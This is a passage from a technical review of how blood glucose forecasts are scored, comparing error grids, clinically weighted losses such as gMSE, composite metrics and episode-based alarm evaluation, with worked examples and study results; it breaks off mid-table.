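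Either view can be reasonable. Someone with a glucose of 60 who is about to have lunch will probably be fine, but someone who is about to drive or go to sleep may not be. For a forecast meant to warn of lows, Clarke's D seems more appropriate, because the forecast missed a low. But the Clarke rules can be too strict near 70. Torimoto and Okada (2026), in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, use 65/80 as an example of a potentially dangerous error in Clarke's zone D, while both Parkes grids place that pair in zone A.

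Here are the zones for all four forecasts from the earlier table, in order of the true values 60, 110, 150, 200 and 280:

| | Clarke | Parkes type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 (wrong only at the low value) | D, A, A, A, A | B, A, A, A, A |
| Forecast 2 (wrong only at the high value) | A, A, A, A, A | A, A, A, A, A |
| Forecast 3 (50 too high everywhere) | D, B, B, B, A | C, B, B, A, A |
| Forecast 4 (order reversed) | E, B, A, B, E | D, B, A, B, C |

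Both grids rank Forecast 2 first, unlike squared error, correlation or the Wasserstein distance. Forecast 2 is the only one of the four that predicts the low. But many papers add zones A and B together and call the total "clinically acceptable". By that measure, Forecasts 1 and 2 tie at 100% on the Parkes grid, so the total doesn't show that Forecast 1 missed the low.

The choice of grid also affects real results. Parkes and colleagues applied both grids to the same set of readings, which 152 patients had taken themselves. Under the new type 1 grid, 98.6% of the readings were acceptable, compared with 95% under the traditional grid.

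### The Parkes grid in the meter standard

Regulators have mostly relied on limits for error size, such as the 15 mg/dL and 15% limits in the international standard ISO 15197. Those limits alone would let 5% of readings be off by any amount, so the 2013 revision also required 99% of readings to fall in zones A and B of the Parkes type 1 grid.

Only large errors count against the second requirement. If the true value is 60 mg/dL, a reading of 90 breaks the 15 mg/dL limit but is acceptable on the grid, where only readings above 95 count against the 99%. A meter could therefore make this error in 5% of its readings and still meet both requirements.

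Meters can also pass the grid requirement and fail the limits on error size. *Accuracy and precision of four main glucometers*, a study of meters in a sub-Saharan African country, found that two of the four met the standard's requirement for the Parkes grid, but none consistently met international limits on error size. The paper also wrongly describes Parkes zone A as readings within 20% of the reference, which is Clarke's definition. The mistake matters near the bottom of the range, because at a true value of 60 the Parkes type 1 zone A includes readings up to 38% too high.

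### The Surveillance Error Grid

Klonoff, Lias and colleagues introduced a third grid in *The surveillance error grid* (2014), arguing that the existing ones reflected outdated medical practice. They worked through the nonprofit Diabetes Technology Society with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and several medical associations. The FDA wanted a way to judge how dangerous an inaccurate meter was when the agency processed recalls.

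*Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis* (Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton, 2014) describes the method in most detail. The developers wrote four patient scenarios, two for each type of diabetes, and 206 clinicians each rated two of them. Clinicians first gave the glucose range that would lead to each of five actions: emergency treatment for a low, sugar by mouth, no action, insulin or a change in exercise and food, and emergency treatment for a high. They then rated the risk of taking each action when the true value required a different one, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).

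Each set of answers is a loss table with five rows and five columns, plus the glucose values at which the clinician would switch actions. One clinician's grid has sharp edges at those values. Because clinicians put the edges in different places, the average of all 412 sets of answers changes almost smoothly across the grid. This average gives a risk score for every pair of whole-number glucose values from 20 to 600 mg/dL, or 581 × 581 = 337,561 scores.

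This removes the abrupt jumps between zones but loses some information. An average risk of 1.5 could mean that most clinicians saw a slight to moderate risk, or that half saw none and half saw a great one. The scores also combine all four scenarios, because the developers found little difference between them, even between people who used insulin and people who didn't. The Parkes experts, by contrast, produced a more tolerant grid for type 2 diabetes than for type 1.

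To connect the scores to the ISO limits, Kovatchev and colleagues simulated meters with realistic errors, using 3,334 pairs for each. They counted a pair as at risk if its score was above 0.5:

| Readings outside the ISO limits | Pairs at risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 15% | 9.3% |
| 25% | 15.8% |

They suggested that a meter with 3.2% or more of its pairs at risk is not accurate enough, and that regulators should examine every pair with a score above 2.5. The 3.2% cutoff comes directly from the 5% that the standard already allowed, so the survey provided no independent evidence for it. They also noted that the percentages depend on the distribution of the data.

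Three years later, the Society published its test of 18 meters on sale in the United States, using the 15 mg/dL and 15% limits to decide which passed. Six passed in all three trials. Abbott, which makes glucose monitors, had funded the program.

### The Diabetes Technology Society grid

The older grids date from when most people measured their glucose with a finger-prick meter. In 2024 the Society published a grid for both meters and CGMs. Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues developed it with a panel of 89 experts and describe it in *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*. They smoothed the borders of the Surveillance Error Grid into straight lines and returned to five zones, from A (no risk) to E (extreme risk). In data from 18 meters, 2.6% of the pairs of meter and reference readings moved from zone A to B, and an equal share moved from B to A.

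Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025) gives the first test results, in which zone A contained 89.7% of readings for one meter, 99.1% for another and 88.3% for a combined set of CGM data.

The panel also compared zone A shares with MARD, the average percentage error, in 22 studies of meters and nine of CGMs. A share of 90% corresponded to a MARD of about 10%, and each additional percentage point in zone A to a MARD about 0.33 points lower. As a formula,

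MARD ≈ 10 − 0.33 × (percentage in zone A − 90)

This gives 10.6% for the CGM data and 7.0% for the better meter. It gives a MARD of 6.7% when every reading is in zone A, so it can't be right for a perfect meter, which has a MARD of 0. It also comes from devices that measure current glucose, so there is little reason to trust it for forecasts an hour ahead.

If the zone A share is closely related to the average error, it adds little information beyond that error. Most of the clinical information would then be in how the remaining readings divide between zone B and the worse zones, which a paper leaves out if it reports only the zone A share.

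The new grid has had little time to be adopted, although the Diabetes Technology Society now offers software for it. David Klonoff, who led the work, told Healio he expected it to become the FDA's definitive tool for clinical accuracy. Its results may not differ much from those of the Parkes grid. According to *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia*, the border between zones A and B is very similar on the two grids, and both would have led to the same conclusions about the meters in that study.

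### Grids for rates of change

Someone whose glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute will reach 70 in 15 minutes, while someone steady at 100 has nothing to worry about. CGMs therefore show the direction of change as well as the value, and an error in either can lead to the wrong treatment.

Kovatchev, Clarke and two colleagues published continuous glucose error grid analysis in 2004 to check both a sensor's glucose values and their rates of change. One grid compares the reported values with the true ones, and its borders shift when glucose is changing quickly, to allow for the sensor's delay. The other compares the reported and true rates of change. The analyst uses each reading's zones on the two grids to classify the reading as accurate, a benign error or a dangerous error, separately for low, normal and high glucose.

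A sensor can do well on both the Clarke grid and the rate grid. *Point and trend accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring using intravenous microdialysis* tested a sensor in seven critically ill patients, with 354 pairs of values. On the Clarke grid, 91% were in zone A and 9% in zone B. On the rate grid, 96% were in zone A, 3.7% in B and 0.3% in C. Seven patients are too few to estimate how often dangerous errors would occur.

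*CG-EGA Python Implementation* (De Bois, 2019) adapts the method to glucose predictions. It takes a series of true values, the matching predictions and the time between them, and reports the shares of accurate predictions, benign errors and erroneous predictions. In the included example, these are 84%, 13% and 4%.

The rate grid can reveal errors in the direction of change that no value grid shows. Suppose glucose rises from 100 to 105 mg/dL in five minutes, and the forecasts for those two times are 104 and 98. Both forecasts are within 7% of the truth and fall in zone A on every value grid, but together they imply that glucose is falling by 1.2 mg/dL a minute when it is rising by 1. This matters if a person or a pump acts on the direction of the forecasts. If the forecasts are used only for an alarm at 70 mg/dL, the rate grid penalizes harmless jitter.

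The 2024 panel made a simpler tool for CGMs, the Trend Accuracy Matrix, which compares categories of reported and true change and assigns one of five levels of risk. According to Healio, reporting slightly too little change is a mild risk, and reporting slightly too much is a moderate one. Greatly underestimating a rise is a high risk, and greatly overestimating it is an extreme one. Overestimating a rise is more dangerous because it can prompt someone to take insulin they don't need. In the panel's combined CGM data, 73% of the reported trends matched the reference category, and no errors were in the most extreme categories.

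### A forecast of 110 every time

Zones A and B together cover a very large part of the Parkes grid. By the type 1 coordinates, a model that always forecasts 110 mg/dL for everyone is in zone A whenever the true value is between 85 and 133 mg/dL, and in zone A or B whenever it is between 70 and 232 mg/dL. For a person whose glucose stays within the wider range, all of the model's forecasts count as clinically acceptable, even though it can never warn of a high or low value.

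This is why a result such as "99% in zones A and B" means little without a baseline's result on the same grid. The usual skill score formula applies, with the percentage in zone A as the score and 100% as the perfect score.

Real devices can also get excellent grid results despite large errors. In *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery*, the sensors had a MARD of 15.3%, and the 95% limits of agreement ran from 46% below the reference to 35% above it, or from 81 to 203 mg/dL at a true value of 150 mg/dL. More than 99.2% of readings were still within the acceptable zones of the Parkes and Clarke grids.

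The zones are coarse at low values too. The Clarke grid and both Parkes grids put 40/60, the earlier example of an error that could hide an emergency, in zone A along with the much less serious 260/240. The Clarke grid does this because a person who sees either 40 or 60 should eat sugar. That makes sense for someone treating themselves, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to call a physician.

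### The glucose values in the sample

The percentages also depend on whose glucose the researchers measured. Suppose a forecaster predicts 90 whenever the true value is 60 and is otherwise perfect. If 20% of the true values are 60, then 80% of the forecasts are in Parkes zone A. If only 4% of the true values are 60, then 96% are in zone A, even though the forecaster still misses every low.

Villena Gonzales, Mobashsher and Abbosh (2019), in *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring*, warn that MARD depends so heavily on the details of a study that comparing devices across studies can mislead. Zone percentages have the same weakness. Two models should therefore be compared on the same patients and time periods, with the results split by true glucose. In the example, 0% of the lows fall in zone A in both samples.

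The FDA does something similar for CGMs that people can use for treatment without a finger-prick check. Torimoto and Okada list a separate FDA requirement for each glucose range, so extra readings in the normal range can't make up for a failure in the low range. For example, at least 85% of values below 70 mg/dL must fall within 15 mg/dL of the reference.

### Treatment has changed

The Parkes survey took place in June 1994. *Experimental and probabilistic model validation of ultrasonic MEMS transceiver*, a paper on a new glucose sensor, points out that this was within a year of the trial that established the benefits of intensive treatment for type 1 diabetes. Today's insulin analogs did not yet exist.

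The age of the survey may explain some ratings that now look far too lenient. Suppose the true value is 150 mg/dL and the reading is 250. The Clarke grid and both Parkes grids put this pair in zone B, which implies little or no effect on the outcome. Under the earlier dosing rule, in which one unit lowers glucose by 50 and the target is 120, the person would take 2.6 units. That would lower their glucose by 130, to 20 mg/dL, unless they ate or noticed the symptoms in time. The experts of 1994 were probably not thinking of patients who calculate a dose from every reading, let alone pumps that do it for them.

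The Clarke and Parkes grids are still common in research, partly because new results need to be comparable with old ones, although Villena Gonzales and colleagues wrote in 2019 that both grids were falling out of use. Reporting a newer grid as well takes almost no extra effort, since software does the calculations.

### Opinions about risk

All the surveys record what clinicians think would happen after a wrong reading, and none measured patients' actual outcomes. Kovatchev and colleagues acknowledge that even a very inaccurate reading leads to the wrong treatment only occasionally, because people also rely on experience and circumstances. They considered the pooled judgment of many clinicians the best available substitute for outcome data.

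The 2014 survey gives some support for this. Responses did not differ significantly between clinicians who treat adults and those who treat children, or among four types of clinician, and differences between US and other clinicians were small. But this agreement shows only that clinicians share a view of the risks, and that view could be wrong. Computer simulations offer a partial check. In those that Kovatchev and colleagues cite, most measures of glucose control began to get worse once meter errors of more than about 10% to 15% were allowed. This supports having a zone for harmless small errors, but it doesn't show where the border between zones C and D belongs.

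### From meters to forecasts

A wrong meter reading may be the only information a person has for several hours. A forecasting system usually issues a new forecast every five minutes, so a bad one may do no harm if the next one corrects it in time. Counting each forecast as a separate point ignores this, and it treats ten consecutive misses during one long period of low glucose the same as ten misses on ten different nights.

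Grids can also reward hedging in forecasts, which isn't a concern with meter readings. Suppose again that glucose has a 20% chance of being 60 and will otherwise be 140. On the Parkes type 1 grid, a forecast of 140 is in zone A if the value is 140 and in zone C if it is 60. A forecast of 90 is in zone B in both cases. A developer who wants the highest share in zones A and B should therefore forecast 90, which is certain to be wrong and gives no warning of the low. Scoring by zone A alone favors 140, which also gives no warning. A grid accepts only one glucose value per forecast, and a single value can't convey a 20% chance of a low.

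Grids are most useful in forecasting for finding dangerous errors. A researcher can list the pairs in zones C, D and E and look at what happened before each one, such as a meal or a missed insulin dose. The overall percentage is less informative, especially when the developer tuned the model to the grid.

### Grids for other patients and quantities

The standard grids are designed for adults and children with diabetes. The study of neonatal meters notes that nobody has developed a grid for newborns, so the standard ones may not reflect the accuracy that newborns' treatment requires.

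Clinicians in the UK made a grid for children with congenital hyperinsulinism, in which the body makes too much insulin and lows are the main danger. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* followed the Parkes approach. In a questionnaire, specialists at the national centers defined five glucose ranges and rated the risk of mistaking one for another, with 63 mg/dL as the limit for a low. The researchers averaged the ratings for 10,000 combinations of values up to 180 mg/dL. Because a grid for these patients needs no detail at values like 400 mg/dL, the researchers could focus the questions on lows.

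Error grids also work for other measurements. *Level of agreement of point-of-care and laboratory HbA1c measurements* uses a three-zone grid for HbA1c, the share of hemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over the past two to three months. Zone A allows a deviation of up to 10%. One patient had 6.5% by the laboratory test and 6.7% by the point-of-care test, which is well inside zone A. A point-of-care result of 6.3% would also have been in zone A, but it would have missed a diabetes diagnosis because the usual diagnostic limit is 6.5%.

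## Penalty functions that weight errors by clinical harm

Zone percentages are too coarse for some purposes. When glucose is 60 mg/dL, every forecast from 83 to 95 falls in zone B of the Parkes type 1 grid. Improving a forecast from 94 to 84 therefore leaves the percentages unchanged, even though the much smaller improvement from 83 to 82 moves it into zone A. Two good models can have almost the same percentages even if one makes clearly smaller errors at low glucose.

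Zone counts are also hard to use in training a neural network. Training adjusts the network in many small steps, each chosen to reduce a loss. A small step usually leaves every forecast in the same zone, so the count doesn't change and can't be used to choose the next step. A smooth penalty can, because it falls slightly whenever a forecast becomes slightly less harmful.

The simplest smooth score is the average risk score from the Surveillance Error Grid, on a scale from 0 to 4. Martinsson, Schliep and colleagues (2019) calculated it for six people with type 1 diabetes in *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, their network had an average risk of 0.186, compared with 0.229 for repeating the last reading. The person with the highest average risk did not have the highest RMSE.

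### Glucose-specific MSE

Del Favero, Facchinetti and Cobelli (2012), in *A Glucose-Specific Metric to Assess Predictors and Identify Models*, kept the squared error but multiplied it by a penalty P for the mistakes they considered most harmful, which are overestimating a low and underestimating a high:

gMSE = mean of P × (forecast − true value)²

P = 1 + 1.5 × (low × over) + 1 × (high × under)

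The four terms in brackets are steps that rise from 0 to 1. Contreras, Oviedo and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized blood glucose prediction*, list these settings, in mg/dL:

| Step | Starts to rise when | Width of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Low | True glucose falls below 85 | 30 |
| Over | The forecast goes above the true value | 10 |
| High | True glucose goes above 155 | 100 |
| Under | The forecast falls below the true value | 20 |

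Treating each step as a straight ramp simplifies the arithmetic. For 60/90, the true value is 25 below the threshold of 85, so the low step is 25/30, or 0.83. The forecast is more than 10 too high, so the over step is 1. This gives P = 1 + 1.5 × 0.83 = 2.25, which raises the squared error from 900 to 2,025. For 280/320, the forecast overestimates an already high glucose value, so P is 1 and the squared error stays at 1,600.

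This reverses the ranking. Over the five readings in the earlier table, Forecast 1, which misses the low, now scores 405, and Forecast 2 scores 320. Curved steps would somewhat change the P of 2.25 for the missed low, but Forecast 2 still ranks first as long as that P is above the ratio of 1.8 calculated earlier.

Del Favero and colleagues tested the measure on two real sets of predictions. The clinically worse set had the lower MSE, but the clinically better set had the lower gMSE. They also showed that gMSE has no local minima, so moving a forecast closer to the truth always lowers the penalty. This makes gMSE suitable for fitting models, although training a neural network can still get stuck for other reasons.

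The weights are mild, since P never exceeds 2.5 for a low or 2 for a high. The earlier pairs 40/60 and 260/240 have the same squared error, and their gMSE values are 1,000 and 800, which is still a small difference for errors of such unequal danger.

The measure also adds no extra penalty for an overestimate that leads to too much insulin. For a true value of 150 and a forecast of 250, P is 1, although the dosing rule used earlier would lower the person's glucose to 20 mg/dL. The squared error is still large, at 10,000, but only because the forecast is 100 mg/dL too high.

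### Measuring errors on a different scale

Another approach is to transform both glucose values first and then calculate an ordinary squared error. Kovatchev and colleagues developed a suitable transformation, the blood glucose risk function, to analyze patients' glucose records. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management* gives it as

f(x) = 1.794 × [(ln x)^1.026 − 1.861]

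where x is glucose in millimoles per litre, or mg/dL divided by 18. The function stretches the low end of the scale and compresses the high end. It is zero at about 112 mg/dL. The limits of the target range, 70 and 180, become −0.88 and +0.88, and the extremes of 20 and 600 become −3.16 and +3.16.

On this scale, 60 is −1.17 and 90 is −0.42, a difference of 0.75, while 280 is 1.72 and 320 is 1.97, a difference of 0.25. The squared error for the missed low is therefore about nine times that for the overestimated high, which reverses the MSE ranking by a much wider margin than gMSE does.

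| True value/forecast | Squared error | gMSE | Squared error on the risk scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/90 | 900 | 2,025 | 0.57 |
| 90/60 | 900 | 900 | 0.57 |
| 280/320 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.06 |
| 40/60 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.56 |
| 260/240 | 400 | 800 | 0.02 |
| 150/250 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.92 |

The risk scale does far better on the pairs 40/60 and 260/240, whose scores now differ by a factor of about 24. But it ignores the direction of the error. It gives the same score, 0.57, to a forecast of 90 when glucose is 60, which can leave a low untreated, and to a forecast of 60 when glucose is 90, which leads to an unnecessary snack. gMSE handles this case better.

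The constants depend on what counts as normal glucose. The flash monitoring study involved people who had had weight-loss surgery, so the researchers recalculated the function for a normal range of 70 to 140 mg/dL and a sensor that reads from 40 to 500. With their constants, 60/90 counts about 31 times as much as 280/320 instead of nine. They used the function to summarize glucose records and not to score forecasts, but a scorer who adopts it has to make the same choice of range. (A later section describes a scale based on estimated costs.)

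Kovatchev's risk indexes square f, so they treat a low and a high as equally risky if their f values are equally far from zero. A scorer should not compare the squared values of the forecast and the truth, because a forecast of 180 would then be scored as perfect when glucose is 70.

### What happens when the weights enter training

Del Favero and colleagues found that models fitted with gMSE were more accurate at low and high glucose than models fitted with MSE. Later attempts have had mixed results.

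Contreras and colleagues used gMSE to evolve prediction formulas for 100 simulated patients. Their two-hour-ahead forecasts had an RMSE of 21 mg/dL, and 98.3% of them fell in zones A and B of the Clarke grid. Nearly all the rest were in zone D, which contains the missed lows and highs that gMSE should discourage. Contreras and colleagues didn't fit the same formulas with plain MSE, so these results don't show how much the weighting contributed.

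Martinsson and colleagues also trained their network with gMSE and were surprised to see no improvement. They gave no figures and noted that a wider search over settings might have produced an improvement.

De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models*, added a penalty for errors in the predicted change. Their coherent loss for a single forecast is

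(true value − forecast)² + c × (true change − predicted change)²

To get the predicted change, the network forecasts glucose 25 and 30 minutes ahead. In the earlier example, glucose rose from 100 to 105, while forecasts of 104 and 98 implied a fall of 6. Forecasts of 107 and 112 would imply a rise of 5. The second forecast in each pair is off by 7, but with c at 2 and changes measured per five minutes, the first pair scores 49 + 2 × 11² = 291 and the second scores 49. The earlier paper *Prediction-Coherent LSTM-based Recurrent Neural Network for Safer Glucose Predictions in Diabetic People* (2020) compares the method's effect to building smoothing into the training.

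A second version adds weights based on continuous glucose error grid analysis, which grades both values and rates of change. Missed lows have a weight of ten, and errors in the rate of change count only if they fall outside zones A and B of the rate grid. These are the results for forecasts 30 minutes ahead in six people with type 1 diabetes. The last column is the model's mean absolute error divided by the error from simply repeating the most recent reading.

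| Training loss | RMSE (mg/dL) | Accurate predictions | Erroneous predictions | Error relative to last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 20.5 | 80.0% | 5.1% | 0.86 |
| Coherent loss | 21.5 | 87.5% | 4.1% | 0.93 |
| Coherent loss with zone weights | 21.7 | 87.0% | 3.5% | 0.92 |
| Same, with no weight on value errors in zones A and B | 47.7 | 90.5% | 2.4% | 2.37 |

The model in the last row is nearly useless, but anyone who selected models by clinical grades alone would choose it because its grades are the best. Its errors are more than twice as large as those from repeating the last reading, because its training did not reward getting closer to the true value once a forecast was in zone A or B.

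De Bois and colleagues propose training the network with MSE first, then retraining it repeatedly, each time reducing by 10% the weight on errors that are already acceptable. Retraining stops when the model meets a clinical target, or when it is no longer more accurate than repeating the last reading. When retraining continued to the second stopping point, 88.7% of the model's predictions were accurate, and its RMSE was 23.5. No standard clinical target exists, so the developer still has to choose one.

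The improvement also varied by glucose level. In a second dataset, of six people with type 2 diabetes, the coherent loss without zone weights lowered the share of accurate predictions during low glucose from 41% to 35%. De Bois and colleagues report that adding the zone weights significantly improved results for low glucose. But a support vector regression, an older and simpler model, reached 69% without any clinical weights. These averages are very uncertain because the patients varied widely, but they suggest that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of loss.

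### Two larger tests

Cichosz, Kronborg and colleagues (2021), in *Penalty weighted glucose prediction models could lead to better clinically usage*, had data from 225 people with type 1 diabetes in an American trial called REPLACE-BG. They trained a neural network with and without weights. In the weighted version, squared errors counted ten times when glucose was below 70 mg/dL and five times when it was between 70 and 100. They tested all the models on people whose data they had not used for training. At 30 minutes the results were:

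| Model | RMSE (mg/dL) | MARD | Parkes zone A | Parkes zone C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without weights | 20.65 | 10.58% | 88.72% | 0.57% |
| Network with weights | 21.63 | 10.26% | 87.23% | 0.28% |
| Boosted trees | 21.01 | 10.79% | 88.19% | 0.68% |
| Bagged trees | 20.31 | 10.30% | 89.03% | 0.66% |
| Straight line through the last 15 minutes | 22.15 | 10.75% | 87.52% | 0.37% |
| Last reading repeated | 25.98 | 12.97% | 82.71% | 0.80% |

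Weighting halved the share of forecasts in zone C and raised RMSE by about 5%. MARD improved slightly, probably because it already gives more weight to errors at low glucose. At 60 minutes, the share of forecasts in zone C fell from 3.38% to 1.96%, and RMSE rose by 9%, from 34.6 to 37.7.

The comparison of the two networks is convincing evidence that the weights caused the change. With roughly 1.1 million test readings, the difference at 30 minutes is about 3,300 fewer forecasts in zone C, or a little under one per person per day. But extending the recent trend in a straight line, which needs no training, also produced fewer forecasts in zone C than any of the unweighted machine learning models, and it achieved about two-thirds of the gain from weighting. Much of the weights' effect was therefore to undo a fault that ordinary training had introduced.

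Zone C includes errors in both directions, so its share doesn't show how many more lows the weighted network caught or how many false lows it predicted. The number of false lows matters because extra weight on low outcomes pulls the best forecast downward, as a later section explains. The trial also excluded people with a history of severe lows, who have the most to gain from a warning.

Passant and Corradini (2026), in *A clinically weighted loss function for risk-sensitive blood glucose forecasting*, used data from the same trial and forecast up to two hours ahead. They weighted errors by glucose range and by their grade in continuous glucose error grid analysis, then compared the result with the same model trained on RMSE:

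| True glucose | RMSE (mg/dL) | Accurate predictions | Erroneous predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.8 → 29.8 | 83.2% → 88.0% | 13.2% → 8.1% |
| In range | 31.8 → 33.8 | 92.6% → 92.4% | 2.7% → 2.4% |
| High | 44.9 → 52.3 | 91.2% → 90.6% | 4.1% → 4.1% |

Some improvement in the grades is expected because they were part of the training loss. The fall in RMSE during lows is a better sign that the model learned to forecast them. In return, RMSE rose by 6% in range and by 16% at high glucose. Passant and Corradini consider performance in those ranges maintained because the grades barely changed there. That judgment is reasonable for someone who wants a warning of lows, but less so for someone who calculates insulin doses from the forecast.

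The model's forecasts could also have improved for lows and worsened for highs simply because it began forecasting lower values everywhere. Reporting the average signed error in each range, along with the number of false lows, would show how much of the gain came from this shift.

### Where the training weights come from

The penalty for a missed low goes up to 2.5 in gMSE and is 10 in the other two schemes that state a number. None of these figures comes from data on patient outcomes. *An AI-based module for interstitial glucose forecasting* instead builds its loss from the international standard for glucose meters, and Sass (2023), in *Enhancements in CGM Forecasting*, developed one from the Parkes grid. Khamesian (2025) uses an optimization algorithm to find the weights for low, normal and high glucose. The resulting model may train well, but glucose data alone cannot show how much a missed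 low harms the patient.

Training weights often also compensate for rarity. De Bois and colleagues advise choosing the weight on missed lows partly by how many lows the dataset contains. This can help a network learn from few examples, but it is a poor reason to use the same weight in a score. The weight in a score should depend only on how bad each error is, because rare lows do less total harm and the average should reflect that.

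A developer can also leave the training loss alone and change how an app uses the forecast. The model in *Enhancing self-management in type 1 diabetes with wearables and deep learning* predicts a range of glucose values, and the app checks whether the lower bound, rather than the central forecast, falls below 70 mg/dL. In the paper's example, checking the lower bound caught two lows that the central forecast would probably have missed. Clinicians can adjust the bound for each patient without retraining the model, but a more cautious bound produces more false alarms.

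### A composite of three measures

*Blood Glucose Prediction Algorithms Require Clinically Relevant Performance Criteria Beyond Accuracy* (Wolff, Schaathun and colleagues, 2025) argues that RMSE favors models that keep predicting values in the target range, because most of the data lie there. Suppose, for example, that 4% of readings are low. One model is off by 40 mg/dL on the lows and by 15 on everything else, for an RMSE of 16.7. Another is off by only 10 on the lows and by 17 on everything else, for an RMSE of 16.8. The first model scores slightly better even though its errors during lows are four times as large.

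Their alternative, the composite glucose prediction metric, combines RMSE with temporal gain and a measure of how well the model predicts lows and highs. *MetaboNet* (2026), which describes a large public dataset, uses similar measures and explains how they work.

Temporal gain is the amount of warning the forecasts provide. The scorer shifts the forecast curve in time until it best matches the measured curve, then subtracts that delay from the forecast horizon. Repeating the last reading as a 30-minute forecast gives a curve that is 30 minutes late, so its gain is zero. A 30-minute forecast whose curve is 20 minutes late has a gain of 10 minutes. Since one delay has to fit the whole record, the gain probably depends more on the large rises after meals than on lows.

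For event prediction, the scorer sorts readings into low, in range and high, finds the share of each group that the model classified correctly, and takes the geometric mean of the three shares. A model that always predicts values in range scores zero, no matter how good its RMSE is.

The geometric mean is not very sensitive to false alarms. For example, a model might classify 1,000 readings, of which 30 are low, 670 in range and 300 high. If it correctly classifies 21 of the lows, 637 of the in-range readings and 240 of the highs, and calls the other 33 in-range readings low, its geometric mean is 0.81. More than half of its predicted lows are false, but removing all 33 false alarms would raise the score only to 0.82.

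Wolff and colleagues compared five methods on the OhioT1DM dataset, which De Bois and Martinsson had also used: repeating the last reading, a naive linear regression, a ridge regression (a linear model that discourages extreme coefficients), a ridge regression trained with a loss that emphasizes rare but critical events, and a model based on physiology. The data-driven method with the lowest RMSE predicted lows and highs poorly. The custom loss improved the ridge regression's predictions of these events. This agrees with the results for neural networks and shows that the problem also affects simple models.

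Combining the three measures into one number requires deciding how many mg/dL of RMSE a minute of warning is worth, and how both compare with a share of detected events. Suppose three models have these results:

| Model | RMSE (mg/dL) | Temporal gain (minutes) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 5 | 0.60 |
| B | 21 | 10 | 0.75 |
| C | 22 | 8 | 0.70 |

Model B is better than C on every measure, so C ranks below B under any positive weights. A and B can each come first, depending on the weights. Wolff and colleagues use Pareto analysis to examine such trade-offs. It discards a model, such as C, if another is better on at least one measure and at least as good on the others, and keeps the rest.

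Pareto analysis is safer than relying on one set of weights because a reader can see the trade-offs of each remaining model. But it can rule out fewer models as a scorer adds measures, and a model may remain because of a small lead that would disappear in another sample of patients. It also doesn't establish whether A or B is better. Someone has to judge whether five more minutes of warning and better detection of lows and highs are worth an extra 3 mg/dL of average error, and the answer may differ between an alarm and a dose calculator.

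## Testing forecasts used for alarms and dosing

A low-glucose alarm has to sound once per episode, early enough for the person to eat. A dose calculator has to predict how glucose would change if the person took more or less insulin. RMSE, zone percentages and weighted penalties compare each forecast separately with the glucose value that followed, so they don't directly test either requirement.

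### Why time points mislead

Suppose a low lasts for ten readings, and two models each forecast glucose 20 minutes ahead. One model misses the first four readings and catches the other six. Its first warning comes just as the low begins, when the sensor already shows it. The other model catches only the first reading, but it issues that forecast 20 minutes before the low. Scoring by time points credits the late model with 60% of the low and the early one with 10%, although only the early one gives the person time to eat.

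Counting false alarms per forecast is just as misleading. A model that issues a forecast every five minutes issues 288 a day, so a false positive rate of 2.5% means about seven false positives. The person hears one needless alarm if all seven come in a row, but seven if they are scattered over the day and night.

### Scoring by episode

*Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024), which is about intensive care, uses three measures that avoid this problem: the share of events that had an alarm in the period before them, the share of alarms that an event followed, and the time from the first alarm to the event. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, built a full procedure of this kind for glucose:

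1. **Define an episode.** A low begins with the first of three consecutive five-minute readings below 70 mg/dL and ends after three consecutive readings at or above 70. A single reading of 69 doesn't count.
2. **Turn forecasts into alarms.** An alarm sounds if any forecast value for the next hour is below a cutoff. The system then stays silent for at least an hour.
3. **Match alarms to episodes.** Each alarm can match at most one low, which must begin within the following hour. Alarms without a match are false.
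4. **Set the cutoff on separate patients.** The scorer picks the cutoff whose rate of false alarms is closest to a budget, such as two per patient per day, without exceeding it. The cutoff then stays fixed for the test patients.
5. **Report recall by warning time.** Recall is the share of lows that the alarms caught. The scorer calculates it for warnings at least 5, 10, 15 minutes ahead and so on, and then separately for different situations, such as nights.

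Suppose a person has lows that begin at 2:00 and 4:30, and alarms sound at 1:35, 3:00 and 4:20. The alarm at 3:00 is false. Recall is 100% if five minutes of warning is enough, 50% if the person needs 15 minutes, and 0% if they need 30.

The cutoff doesn't have to be 70 mg/dL. If a model's forecasts are always 10 mg/dL too high, raising the cutoff by 10 mg/dL gives the same alarms as correcting the forecasts, so constant errors don't affect the procedure's result, although they would raise the RMSE.

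Many studies report the average warning time instead. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (2026) calculates it over detected events only, which is common but can make a poor model look good. A model that catches two lows out of ten, each 40 minutes ahead, has a longer average than one that catches nine, each 20 minutes ahead. To guard against this, the vineyard study also reports how many events each model detected. Its test year had only eight events, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by 12.5 percentage points, and the study warns that such a difference doesn't show that a model is better.

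### Warnings in four clinical trials

Namazi and Shakeri applied their procedure to recordings from four trials of automated insulin pumps. They trained separate models for each trial, used 10% of the patients to set the cutoffs and kept about 20% for testing. The table shows which trained model did best on each measure. The RMSE and Parkes results are for forecasts 60 minutes ahead.

| Trial | Ages | Test patients | Lowest RMSE (mg/dL) | Fewest forecasts in Parkes zones C to E | Most lows caught at least 15 minutes ahead |
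|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 14–71 | 24 | AttenGluco (22.0) | PatchMLP (0.60%) | DLinear (91.6%) |
| DCLP5 | 6–13 | 20 | GRU (30.7) | AttenGluco (2.25%) | AttenGluco (60.4%) |
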